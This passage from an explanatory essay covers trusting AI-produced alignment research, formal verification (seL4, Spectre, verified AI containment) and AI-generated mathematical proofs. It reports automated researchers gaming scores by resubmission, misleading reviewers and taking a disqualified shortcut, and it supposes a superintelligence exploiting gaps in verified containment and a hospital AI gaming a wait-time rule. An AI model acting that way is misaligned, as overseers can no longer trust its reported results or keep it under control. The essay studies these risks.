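Developers have begun to give some of this work to AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five copies worked on each problem at once. They read a survey of published research, proposed a training method, tried it on the model for about half an hour and received a score. They could see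 one another's results, and continued for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method had closed. If a model gave honest answers in 60% of cases and training raised this to 90%, the method had gained 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The study used three to five tests for each problem and multiplied their scores, so a method that improved the model on all but one test still scored zero.

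The best methods also worked on tests the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because they could keep revising their methods and the study counted the best of roughly 150 attempts. The humans could not revise their ideas. Anthropic presents the result as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

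People can read what the automated researchers did. Before each experiment, a copy of Claude had to write a short paper explaining the method, its motivation and its data. Another copy checked the paper against the code and rejected the paper if it didn't match or left out something important. Most methods were also familiar. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers. This approach is based on published work, so someone who knows the field could follow it.

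A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, the automated researcher had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about what the method did. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners had involved cheating, but they say their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future one might.

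An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gave nine copies of Claude a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as it would have with perfect teaching. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies of Claude later reached 0.97. On mathematics questions, one copy took a shortcut by ignoring the weak teacher and telling the strong model to choose the most common answer. Anthropic's researchers noticed the shortcut and disqualified it. They say that people can still interpret the automated researchers' work, but warn that later systems might produce an "alien science" that humans find hard to check.

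A person can understand something learned from such an assistant even though nobody can read the assistant's weights, just as a student can understand trigonometry though nobody can read the teacher's brain. Understanding depends on whether the explanation is true and whether the learner can use it without the teacher. A researcher who can correctly predict from one of the short papers what would happen with different training data understands the method as well as if a colleague had written the paper.

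But an explanation can be persuasive and wrong, and this is a greater danger with an assistant than with a tool like Espresso, because an engineer can check every entry in Espresso's output against the original table. The hidden tests in the August study showed that the methods worked, but a method can work for a different reason from the one its paper gives. The automated reviewers could confirm that the paper described the code, but not why the code reduced deception. They were also copies of the model that wrote the paper, so they might miss the same errors. To find out whether the stated reason is right, someone would have to change the part that is supposed to matter and see whether the effect disappears. People could do this for a few important methods, but not for all 1,601.

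### Asking decision-makers what they understand

Whoever decides whether to release an AI system depends on many other people, and increasingly on documents that AI systems helped to write. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that such documents can look coherent even if nobody understands them. A well-written *safety case*, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this sign is becoming less reliable.

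One proposal is for decision-makers to write a statement of what they personally understand about four things: the safety case, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to explain each one, reason about it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. One test is to defend the safety case without help from an AI system. Another is to find the mistake in a plausible piece of AI-generated text.

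The statement also distinguishes *direct grasp*, where decision-makers can reconstruct part of the argument themselves, from *warranted deference*, where they can't but have good reasons to trust the people who can. Hardwig's point about dependence on others still holds, but people are expected to write the dependence down. If an executive defers to an engineer and the engineer defers to an AI system, a reader can see that nobody in the chain has a direct grasp.

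Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two cases on paper, one of them a fictional robot company that wants an AI system to write its code. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the safety case, the system and even the decision. They designed tests for decision-makers but have not tried them, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish people who understand from people who only seem to.

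The statement must also list what the decision-maker doesn't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive who doesn't know how an evaluation works might need only its result, and Barrett and colleagues would count that ignorance as harmless. Allowing such gaps is sensible because no one can understand everything, but it requires people to know in advance which gaps are harmless. If Janeba's rival account of the Pentium is right, somebody at Intel wrote a faulty proof that the chip would never use the five missing entries, and would have listed them as a harmless gap.

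## What can formal verification establish about a system nobody fully follows?

Formal verification can show that a property holds in more cases than anyone could test, even in a system too large for anyone to follow. Intel couldn't have tested its Pentium on every pair of 64-bit numbers, for example, but a proof can cover them all. In 2023, engineers reported that, after they divided the problem into smaller parts, a computer proved a design for 64-bit division correct in 7.5 hours. But a proof is about a written specification and a mathematical model of the system, and people can get either wrong.

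### The lift and its doors

Suppose engineers want to verify a lift controller. They first specify that the lift must never move while its doors are open. They then build a model that records only whether the doors are open and whether the motor is running. At the start, the doors are closed and the motor is off. The controller can close the doors or stop the motor at any time, but it can open the doors only if the motor is off, and start the motor only if the doors are closed.

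To prove that the model meets the specification, the engineers check each action. Opening the doors can't break the rule, because it can happen only when the motor is off. Starting the motor can't break it either, because it can happen only when the doors are closed. Closing the doors and stopping the motor are always harmless. The lift starts in a safe state and no action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, so it stays safe however long it runs. Engineers call a rule like this, which holds at the start and after every step, an *invariant*.

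Finally, a proof assistant checks the proof, using a core program small enough for people to examine closely. The engineers can use any method to find the proof, including software they don't trust, because a correct core will reject an invalid proof.

Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, nobody has to read it, but somebody still has to examine the specification and the model. Suppose a proof shows that a lift controller never moves the lift with its doors open, but the model leaves out the door latch. The proof is valid for that model, yet if a worn latch lets the real doors slide open while the controller still registers them as closed, the lift can move with its doors open.

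### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the core of an operating system. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so one mistake in it can expose everything on the computer. In July 2009, a team in Sydney finished proving that seL4 meets its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

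Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the proof of the kernel's correctness was too large for anyone on the team to keep fully in their head, and far too large to check by hand. The team still understood the kernel part by part, because to write the proof, they had to work out why each part was safe. The proof assistant then confirmed that these separate pieces of understanding fitted together, which is where large chip projects often go wrong.

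The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel: a specification of what it should do, a more detailed design, and the C code. They proved that the design allows only behavior that the specification allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. The code therefore never does anything the specification forbids.

Proving that a kernel obeys its specification doesn't establish every property we might want, such as confidentiality. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to run either of two waiting programs next. A kernel that runs the first program when a secret bit is 0, and the second when it is 1, always obeys the specification, but anyone watching the order can learn the secret. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that they had to remove such free choices from the specification before they could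 prove that the seL4 kernel keeps data confidential. This took 18.5 person-months.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while proving it correct took 20.5, including nine spent building general tools. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before the team began to verify it in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips. In one place, for instance, the code checked for zero, but the hardware uses 255 to signal that no device needs attention.

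The team also has to repair the proof whenever the kernel changes. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but reverifying the kernel took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that other parts of the proof relied on. The proofs now run to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a violation of the proved properties in the kernel's verified code since 2009. In the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, such as the startup code. The project is reporting on its own work, and its claim about the verified code covers only the properties the team proved. Still, the contrast within one kernel is good evidence that the proofs made a difference.

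### Failures around the proofs

A *compiler* translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program do the wrong thing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. If the versions from two compilers printed 5 and the version from a third printed 7, the third compiler was probably wrong.

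Three years of compiler testing found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of a widely used compiler got a comparison between 1 and 255 wrong.

They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves what a program does. It produced wrong code too, but the errors came from parts that the proof didn't cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing it, the version under development was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. A proof covers every program that meets its assumptions, so random tests are most useful for finding errors in the parts of a compiler that the proof leaves out.

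Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16, of which 11 were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. None were in the verified protocols, where mature unverified systems often have bugs.

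In one system, the server crashed when only part of a client's request arrived, because its code handled only complete requests. In another, the network could deliver the same update twice. If a user set an entry to "no" and then changed it to "yes", a late copy of the first update could change it back to "no" after somebody had acted on the "yes". Two bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

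The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about verified software in general. The bugs' location is more useful, because the connecting layers, specifications and auxiliary tools usually came to only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore build a testing kit for these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Sometimes the mistake is in the model of the hardware. In January 2018, researchers announced a flaw called Spectre that affected most modern processors. To save time, these processors predict the outcome of a check and continue before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results.

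Suppose a program has a list of 16 letters and checks that a requested position is on the list before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then asks for position 1,000, which holds a letter of someone else's password. Before the check finishes, the processor reads that letter and uses it to choose one of 256 blocks of memory to load. When the check fails, the processor cancels the results, but the block stays in a fast store called the cache. The attacker then times a read of each block, and the fastest one identifies the letter.

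A model that includes only the official results of each instruction leaves out the cancelled read. A proof that no program can read another's data can therefore be correct about that model while the attack still works. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they assumed the hardware was correct and did not analyse leaks through the cache. Readers who knew this would not have expected their proofs to rule out an attack like Spectre, but few people read a proof's assumptions that closely.

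### Proving something about a neural network

Trained networks have no programmer who arranged them to be easy to verify, but their arithmetic is simple. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small network might have one input, *x*, and two ReLU units:

f(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method is to find the range of each unit separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

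These bounds are correct but too loose to prove what we want. The output could reach 2 only if *x* were 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same *x*. Splitting the input range at 1, where the second unit switches on, gives tighter bounds. From 0 to 1, the second unit gives zero, so f(*x*) = *x*, which is between 0 and 1. From 1 to 2, f(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output's true range is therefore 0 to 1, so it never exceeds 1.

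Each unit can be on or off, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Sixty units can have more than 10¹⁸, which would take a computer about 36,500 years to check at a million a second. Many combinations never occur, and software can often rule out large groups of them at once. But in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a given rule is NP-complete. Checking whether a particular input breaks the rule is easy, but determining whether such an input exists is NP-hard, like the search for small circuits in a network.

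The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Such a puzzle might have a row of switches and a hundred conditions, such as "at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* must be on". With 1 for on and 0 for off, 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 if the switches meet this condition and 0 if they don't. If a condition includes "*b* is off" instead, we replace *b* with 1 − *b*. A network that adds up the hundred results outputs 100 only if the switches meet every condition.

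Inputs such as 0.5 could otherwise let the output reach 100 without solving the puzzle, so for each switch *x* the network also subtracts *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Proving that the output never reaches 100 then means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a fast way to settle every puzzle of this kind.

In practice, the difficulty of a proof depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs it has to cover. By 2025, the leading tools could handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights, mostly to prove that tiny changes to one picture would not change the network's answer. Within such a small range, most units stay on or stay off throughout, so the proof has fewer cases to check. Large language models have billions of weights.

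The property is also modest. A network that called every picture a cat would satisfy it, because its answer would never change. Nobody has a specification for "recognises cats" that covers every possible picture, and specifying "gives good advice" for a language model would be even harder.

### Proving part of the system

People can prove something useful about a large AI system without verifying its whole network. One approach is to extract a skill from the network as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes software that analyzed a trained network, wrote the algorithm the network had learned as a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the network's training data. People can then run the program instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example.

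Replacing a neural network with verified programs only works for skills that somebody, or some AI system, can write down. The research agenda *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could usually program a method they had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method their brain uses to recognise their mother. A system made entirely of verified programs would therefore probably lose some of the network's abilities.

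Engineers can also leave the AI system unverified and prove something about what surrounds it. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks, such as one for secret documents and one for top-secret documents, without letting information pass between them. The routing software is a copy of Linux with about a million lines of code, and the designers assume that it will leak data in any way it can.

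A manager program of about 2,000 lines connects each copy of Linux to only one of the two networks. When the user switches networks, the manager destroys the old copy, clears the network cards and starts a new copy. The seL4 kernel keeps Linux from reaching anything else, so the designers don't need to know what Linux's million lines of code do. Klein's team had built this device but had not yet proved every link between its design and the kernel.

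An AI system could take the place of Linux in such a design. There is some evidence that the approach works against human attackers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components held up against sustained attacks in tests on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But an AI system has to communicate with people to be useful. A proof about the kernel might guarantee that the AI's emails go only to approved addresses, but not that they are honest.

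A third approach is to require a proof with each output. An AI system that writes a program could also supply a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small checker could reject any program whose proof fails. Ammann wants to do the same for controllers of physical machinery. Suppose a controller has to keep a tank at 60°C, and we can prove that it at least halves the difference from that target each minute. If the tank starts 4° too hot, it will be within 2° of the target after one minute and within 1° after two, and will never be more than 4° off.

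A quantity that falls like this may be hard to find for a complicated controller. An AI system can train a second network to compute one, and a verifier can then check that it falls throughout the permitted range. Finding such a quantity is usually much harder than checking it, although checking can also be slow for large networks.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI system supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be general and would then need its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge everything another system does. But a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules, so a simple program can check a proof written by a superintelligence. The checker must still reject safe outputs for which nobody has found a proof, and it can't judge anything the specification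 leaves out.

### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the more ambitious proposal of extending these proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

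The world model can be incomplete. For example, suppose a warehouse cart travels at 4 metres a second and must stop before it hits anything in its path. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ measures how well the wheels grip the floor, and *g* is 9.8. The engineers don't know μ for every patch of floor, but they are confident that it is never below 0.4. The cart then needs at most 16/(2 × 0.4 × 9.8), or about 2 metres, to stop. If it brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is 3 metres ahead, it will always stop in time.

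The model is conservative because it assumes less grip than the cart will usually have. But if someone spills oil and μ falls to 0.1, the cart will need about 8 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle. The guarantee therefore depends on the floor providing at least the assumed grip. Bounds on probability also depend on the model's assumptions. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million within the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, we can conclude only that the overall risk is at most about 1%.

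In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that this kind of proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They reason that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible, so limits that rest on proofs should hold however capable the machine becomes. They also expect AI systems to find the proofs. In a talk, Tegmark says it should be illegal to release a general AI without at least a numerical limit on its risks, as it is for medicines.

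Critics accept the point about mathematics but doubt that it applies to the physical world. They say physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things, and that even perfect rules would be of little use without accurate data about the world's current state.

To prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything dangerous, we would need to know what every possible sequence would do in a living body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since researchers don't even know what all human DNA does.

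Defenders reply that a model needs only enough detail for the property in question. For the DNA machine, engineers could probably verify a simpler specification today, such as refusing any order that matches a list of known dangerous sequences. But that isn't the guarantee people wanted, because a sequence missing from the list could be just as dangerous.

Defenders also say that the limited use of formal methods so far is weak evidence about the future, because AI systems will be better at mathematics and more capable attackers will give people a stronger reason to use proofs. This is a good answer to the complaint that proofs take a lot of work, but making them easier to produce doesn't show what an unknown sequence does.

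Spectre is also a problem for the claim that proofs would hold against a superintelligence. Attackers could exploit a part of the processor that the proofs' models left out, so they didn't have to do anything mathematically impossible. A superintelligence trying to escape its limits would presumably look for such gaps, and might be much better than we are at finding them. The proposal is strongest where people build the environment and can describe it exactly, as with computer memory, and weakest for harms that depend on human bodies or minds.

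*Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this can't replace other work on AI safety. Developers who offered only verified tools would struggle to compete with those who offered generally capable AI.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in fields such as energy or clinical trials only with a mathematical guarantee. The programme set aside £18 million for a team to train AI models for this work.

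ARIA never appointed the team. It cancelled that part of the programme and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview ARIA (2025) published that November, the director at the time explains that he had come to expect ordinary advances in AI to supply many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who has since become director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

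The programme has also turned from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and better security is urgently needed. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

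Proofs need to take less labor than they did for seL4. The proofs specific to that kernel took about 11 person-years for 7,500 lines of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need almost 1,500 person-years. Klein expected ordinary software to be easier to verify because its parts depend on one another less than a kernel's do, but he still considered full correctness proofs infeasible for systems with millions of lines. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, so the amount of unverified code is growing quickly.

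AI agents that also wrote the proofs could save people much of this effort. But a team that finds its own invariants learns why its program works, as seL4's developers did. If an AI system finds the invariants, the team will know that the property holds but may not know why.

### What the specification leaves out

As machines take over the proofs, people have to rely more on specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects that these will need the most careful human attention, and wants tools to help people find unusual cases and hidden assumptions in them.

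A system can meet its specification and still do something nobody wanted. In one of the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, so the server could act twice on a message that arrived twice. This might not matter for a request to read a file, but it would for a bank transfer.

The developers of seL4 test even verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they intended. They have also proved security properties that are closer to what users care about. A user may not be able to judge a kernel's long technical specification, but can easily understand the statement that one program can't change another's data without permission.

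A specification for avoiding harm in general is much harder to write. Suppose an AI system manages a hospital and must ensure that no emergency patient waits more than four hours. It could meet this rule by moving patients into a corridor after three hours, or by leaving them in the ambulance so that the wait doesn't officially start. The hospital could forbid both, but the system might find another way to meet the rule without treating anyone sooner.

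Ammann suggests, as one kind of specification, a limit on how much the system may increase the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The hospital would still have to define a harmful outcome and decide how much extra risk was acceptable. Patients, doctors and taxpayers might disagree about both, and no proof can settle the disagreement. ARIA has therefore looked for social scientists and legal scholars to study how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

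AI systems can help here too, for example by describing cases that a draft specification allows and asking whether people want to allow them. But an AI system that drafts the specification, writes the program and proves that they match could leave out the rule its users care about most. The proof checker would still accept the result, because it checks only the proof that the program matches the specification.

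## Can people rely on an answer they could not have found and do not understand?

Mathematicians usually know exactly which statement they want to prove, so they have less trouble with specifications than software engineers do. For fifty years they have argued instead about whether to accept a proof that nobody can read.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. They started by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of these.

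The smallest map that needed five colours couldn't contain a country with only three neighbours. If we merged that country into one of its neighbours, the map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough for it. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, which would leave a fourth for the country when we put it back. Appel and Haken made a list of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries that the smallest map couldn't contain for similar reasons. They also showed that the map would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, so no such map exists. Checking the arrangements took over a thousand hours of computer time.

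In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read it through and follow each step. He argued that people who believed the theorem were relying partly on empirical evidence that computers are reliable, and that mathematicians who accepted the theorem as proved had changed what they meant by "proof". Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, not what makes it one.

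Checking a proof by reading it can also fail. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem that was short enough for any mathematician to read, but Percy Heawood did not find the mistake in it until eleven years later.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a proof of the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). It was based on a later version of the original proof, with 633 arrangements. People now had to trust only a small checker that many other proofs also rely on, instead of programs written for this one problem. This settled most doubts about whether the theorem was true, but it didn't help anyone better understand why four colours are enough.

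In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that their real aim was to advance human understanding of mathematics.

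### The proofs of 2026

Appel and Haken's computer carried out a plan that people had devised, but in 2026 AI systems began to devise the plans too. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Within a week, others had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, 2026).

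Later results have been harder to understand. In September, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said the paper "is not written for humans".

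On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a proof assistant. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were published without full verification.

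The manuscripts still vary widely in how thoroughly they have been checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to survey 38 of the most prominent groups and recorded formal proofs of the main result for 19, but did not run any of the proofs. Liu reports that a checking program from his own research group found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked in 11 OpenAI preprints. Since the program is also an AI system, other mathematicians will have to confirm its findings.

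People have understood at least one of the major results. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 1/2. One of the October manuscripts, 49 pages long, proves this for real parts greater than 7/8. A few weeks later the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many ideas people had already toyed with but never put together.

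On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper explaining the proof. He had said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself.

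The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they had used several proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, thinks the proof is extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet.

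The length of the code does not explain why the proof is hard to understand. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude also produced about 14 million lines of Lean in eleven days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had understood that proof for decades. They may also find another way to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that they are working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

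### What a person still has to read

As with verified software, somebody still has to read the statement that Alpöge's code proves and the definitions it uses, because the statement may not mean what people think.

Familiar symbols can have unfamiliar definitions. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. This is convenient for programmers and harmless if everyone knows about it, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction could mistake a trivial theorem for a surprising discovery.

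A statement can also depend on a condition that nothing meets. Lean would accept a proof of "if *n* is an odd number divisible by 2, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" because no such *n* exists, but the proof would not show that the hypothesis is true. In a real theorem, the contradiction might be hidden among a dozen technical conditions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns about this problem and about formal statements that are weaker than the originals. To catch such errors, the researchers had one AI model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original. This check is useful, but people who rely on it are trusting two more models.

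Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, reports that a research team asked an automated system to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Mathlib lacked some of the mathematics needed, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed the formalisation by including the two deepest results as explicit assumptions in the theorem.

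The Riemann hypothesis carries much less of this risk. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof. The statement is only a few lines long, though a reader also has to trust the library's definition of the zeta function. The volunteers confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement and had added no assumptions. The Navier–Stokes result is less clear because, as Liu notes, people dispute whether its formal statement matches the informal one.

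A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The error was factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might have thought the original argument was sound.

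Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. In one place, the paper states a stronger bound than the corresponding Lean code proves, and the two use different arguments. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem and don't claim the paper is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, mathematicians who study the paper to understand the result are reading an argument that no machine has checked.

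### Is a correct proof enough?

Park thinks that a proof is a product, whereas understanding is a capacity that people have to maintain. A city with an automated water plant still employs engineers who understand water chemistry, because every complicated system eventually fails in a way that its designers didn't foresee. Mathematicians need years of training to acquire this kind of judgement, and a country that stops training them can't quickly replace them. He says recorded lectures are no substitute for this training, just as a library of videos wouldn't prepare someone to perform open-heart surgery.

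Park's best evidence is that Nanda and colleagues could decode their adding network only because they recognised the trigonometry in it. He wants AI systems whose reasoning has serious consequences to put their most important claims into a form that machines can check. He accepts that a valid proof may start from false premises or answer the wrong question, so he also wants people who can spot these errors.

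De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, which Alpöge's code so far does not. Mathematicians value these qualities, but including them in the definition of a proof doesn't change what people can rely on. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and they now have excellent grounds for believing the conclusions.

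Other mathematicians think AI will add to human understanding. According to The Decoder, Abhishek Saha wrote on X that current models are at least as good as a solid, tireless PhD student in his field. He had spent a day using a model for routine work that would once have taken him weeks. Trefor Bazett expects AI and human ingenuity to bring a golden age of mathematics. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the proof comes first and the understanding later, as happened with the unit distances.

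The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reducing 49 pages to half a page required the training that Park wants to protect, and Liu, who builds AI tools for mathematics, thinks people who understand and explain a solution contribute more than those who find it. They disagree about whether young mathematicians will still acquire that ability if machines solve the problems they used to practise on. The AI proofs are only a few months old, so there is little evidence either way. In 2000, Timothy Gowers predicted a golden age of this kind, but he expected it to be short.

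### Why checking can be easier than finding

People can often check an answer they could never have found. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August 2026, three people working with Claude announced one with 668 rows, which had been the smallest size for which nobody knew whether one existed. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill a grid that large, so nobody could have tried them all. But a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in about a second, and the result doesn't depend on who or what found the grid, or how.

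Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. *P* contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. *NP* contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate, such as a completed grid, that an algorithm can check within the same kind of time limit. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and therefore that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this.

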